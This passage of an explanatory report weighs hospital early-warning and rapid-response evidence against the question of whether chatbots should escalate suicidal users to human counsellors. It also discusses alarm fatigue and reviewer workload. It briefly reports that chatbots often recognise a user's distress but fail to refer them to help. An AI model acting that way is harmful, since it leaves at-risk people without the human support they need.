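A trial to test whether escalation saves lives would have to be enormous, even if it enrolled only users who disclose suicidal thoughts. Unexpected deaths occurred about once per 1,000 admissions in MERIT, while suicide kills about 9 people in 100,000 a year worldwide. Researchers would probably have to measure something more common than deaths, such as suicide attempts or whether the user reached a human helper.

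Staff also often failed to call the team, which had seen only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Nix described a comparable gap in chatbots, which often spot distress but fail to refer the user. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, a later analysis of the MERIT data, found that hospitals where more of the calls came early had fewer serious adverse events. Better-run hospitals may have been better at both calling early and preventing these events. But *Emergency critical care*, a review of emergency treatment for critical illness, also reports that mature, dedicated teams did best where staff had to call them. This favours a fixed rule that chatbots must offer a counsellor when certain signs appear, instead of leaving the offer to the model's discretion, though users could still decline.

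By 2021, the wider evidence on warning scores and response teams was no more encouraging. Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* covered 11 studies in 282 hospitals and concluded that such scores and teams may make little or no difference to deaths, unplanned intensive care admissions or length of stay. Most of the evidence was low-certainty.

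Results have looked better where software raises the alarm. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after the hospital began sending abnormal readings to the response team automatically. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263, but other things may have changed between the two periods. The system in Escobar and colleagues' *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) is the closest to escalation from a chatbot. Software calculated each patient's risk, and remote nurses reviewed the records of high-risk patients and passed their findings to the hospital's response team. HealthDay (2020) reports that the programme was associated with lower mortality. The study wasn't a randomised trial, but it suggests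 that a remote reviewer can be useful when someone is ready to go to the patient.

Randomised trials have since provided evidence. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested software that uses the frequency and content of nurses' notes to gauge how closely they are watching a patient, and infers the patient's risk from that. It shows everyone on the care team a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly. The trial covered 74 hospital units and 60,893 hospital stays. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch equates to one death avoided for every 250 patients. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, possibly because staff acted sooner. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024)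 reports a trial with 15,965 patients in which warning doctors about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death also reduced mortality.

These trials show that an automated warning can save lives when it reaches people who can act on it, but not that a similar warning would work for a chatbot user. The hospital patients were already in bed, with staff nearby and treatments such as oxygen that can work within minutes. Rossetti's system also depends on skilled observers. She said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it would not work without the nurses' decisions and expert opinions. Nobody with a nurse's training is watching Marek, so the software has no such judgement to draw on.

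Hospital staff who hear many alarms over a long period become less sensitive to them, and then ignore them or respond late, according to *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*. Poor timing makes this worse. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. Training can help somewhat. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* found that intensive care nurses responded 15% to 23% faster after their unit introduced a simple reminder.

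At Duke University Hospital, software sends the nurse in charge of the response team 8.7 notifications a day, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. A chatbot reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would see 72 in a six-hour day. With the less accurate detector described earlier, about nine of the 72 would be real. The reviewer would spend most of the day confirming that people were all right, and could easily come to assume the next person was too. A company could check for this by adding test conversations with known answers to the queue and recording whether reviewers miss more of them towards the end of a shift.
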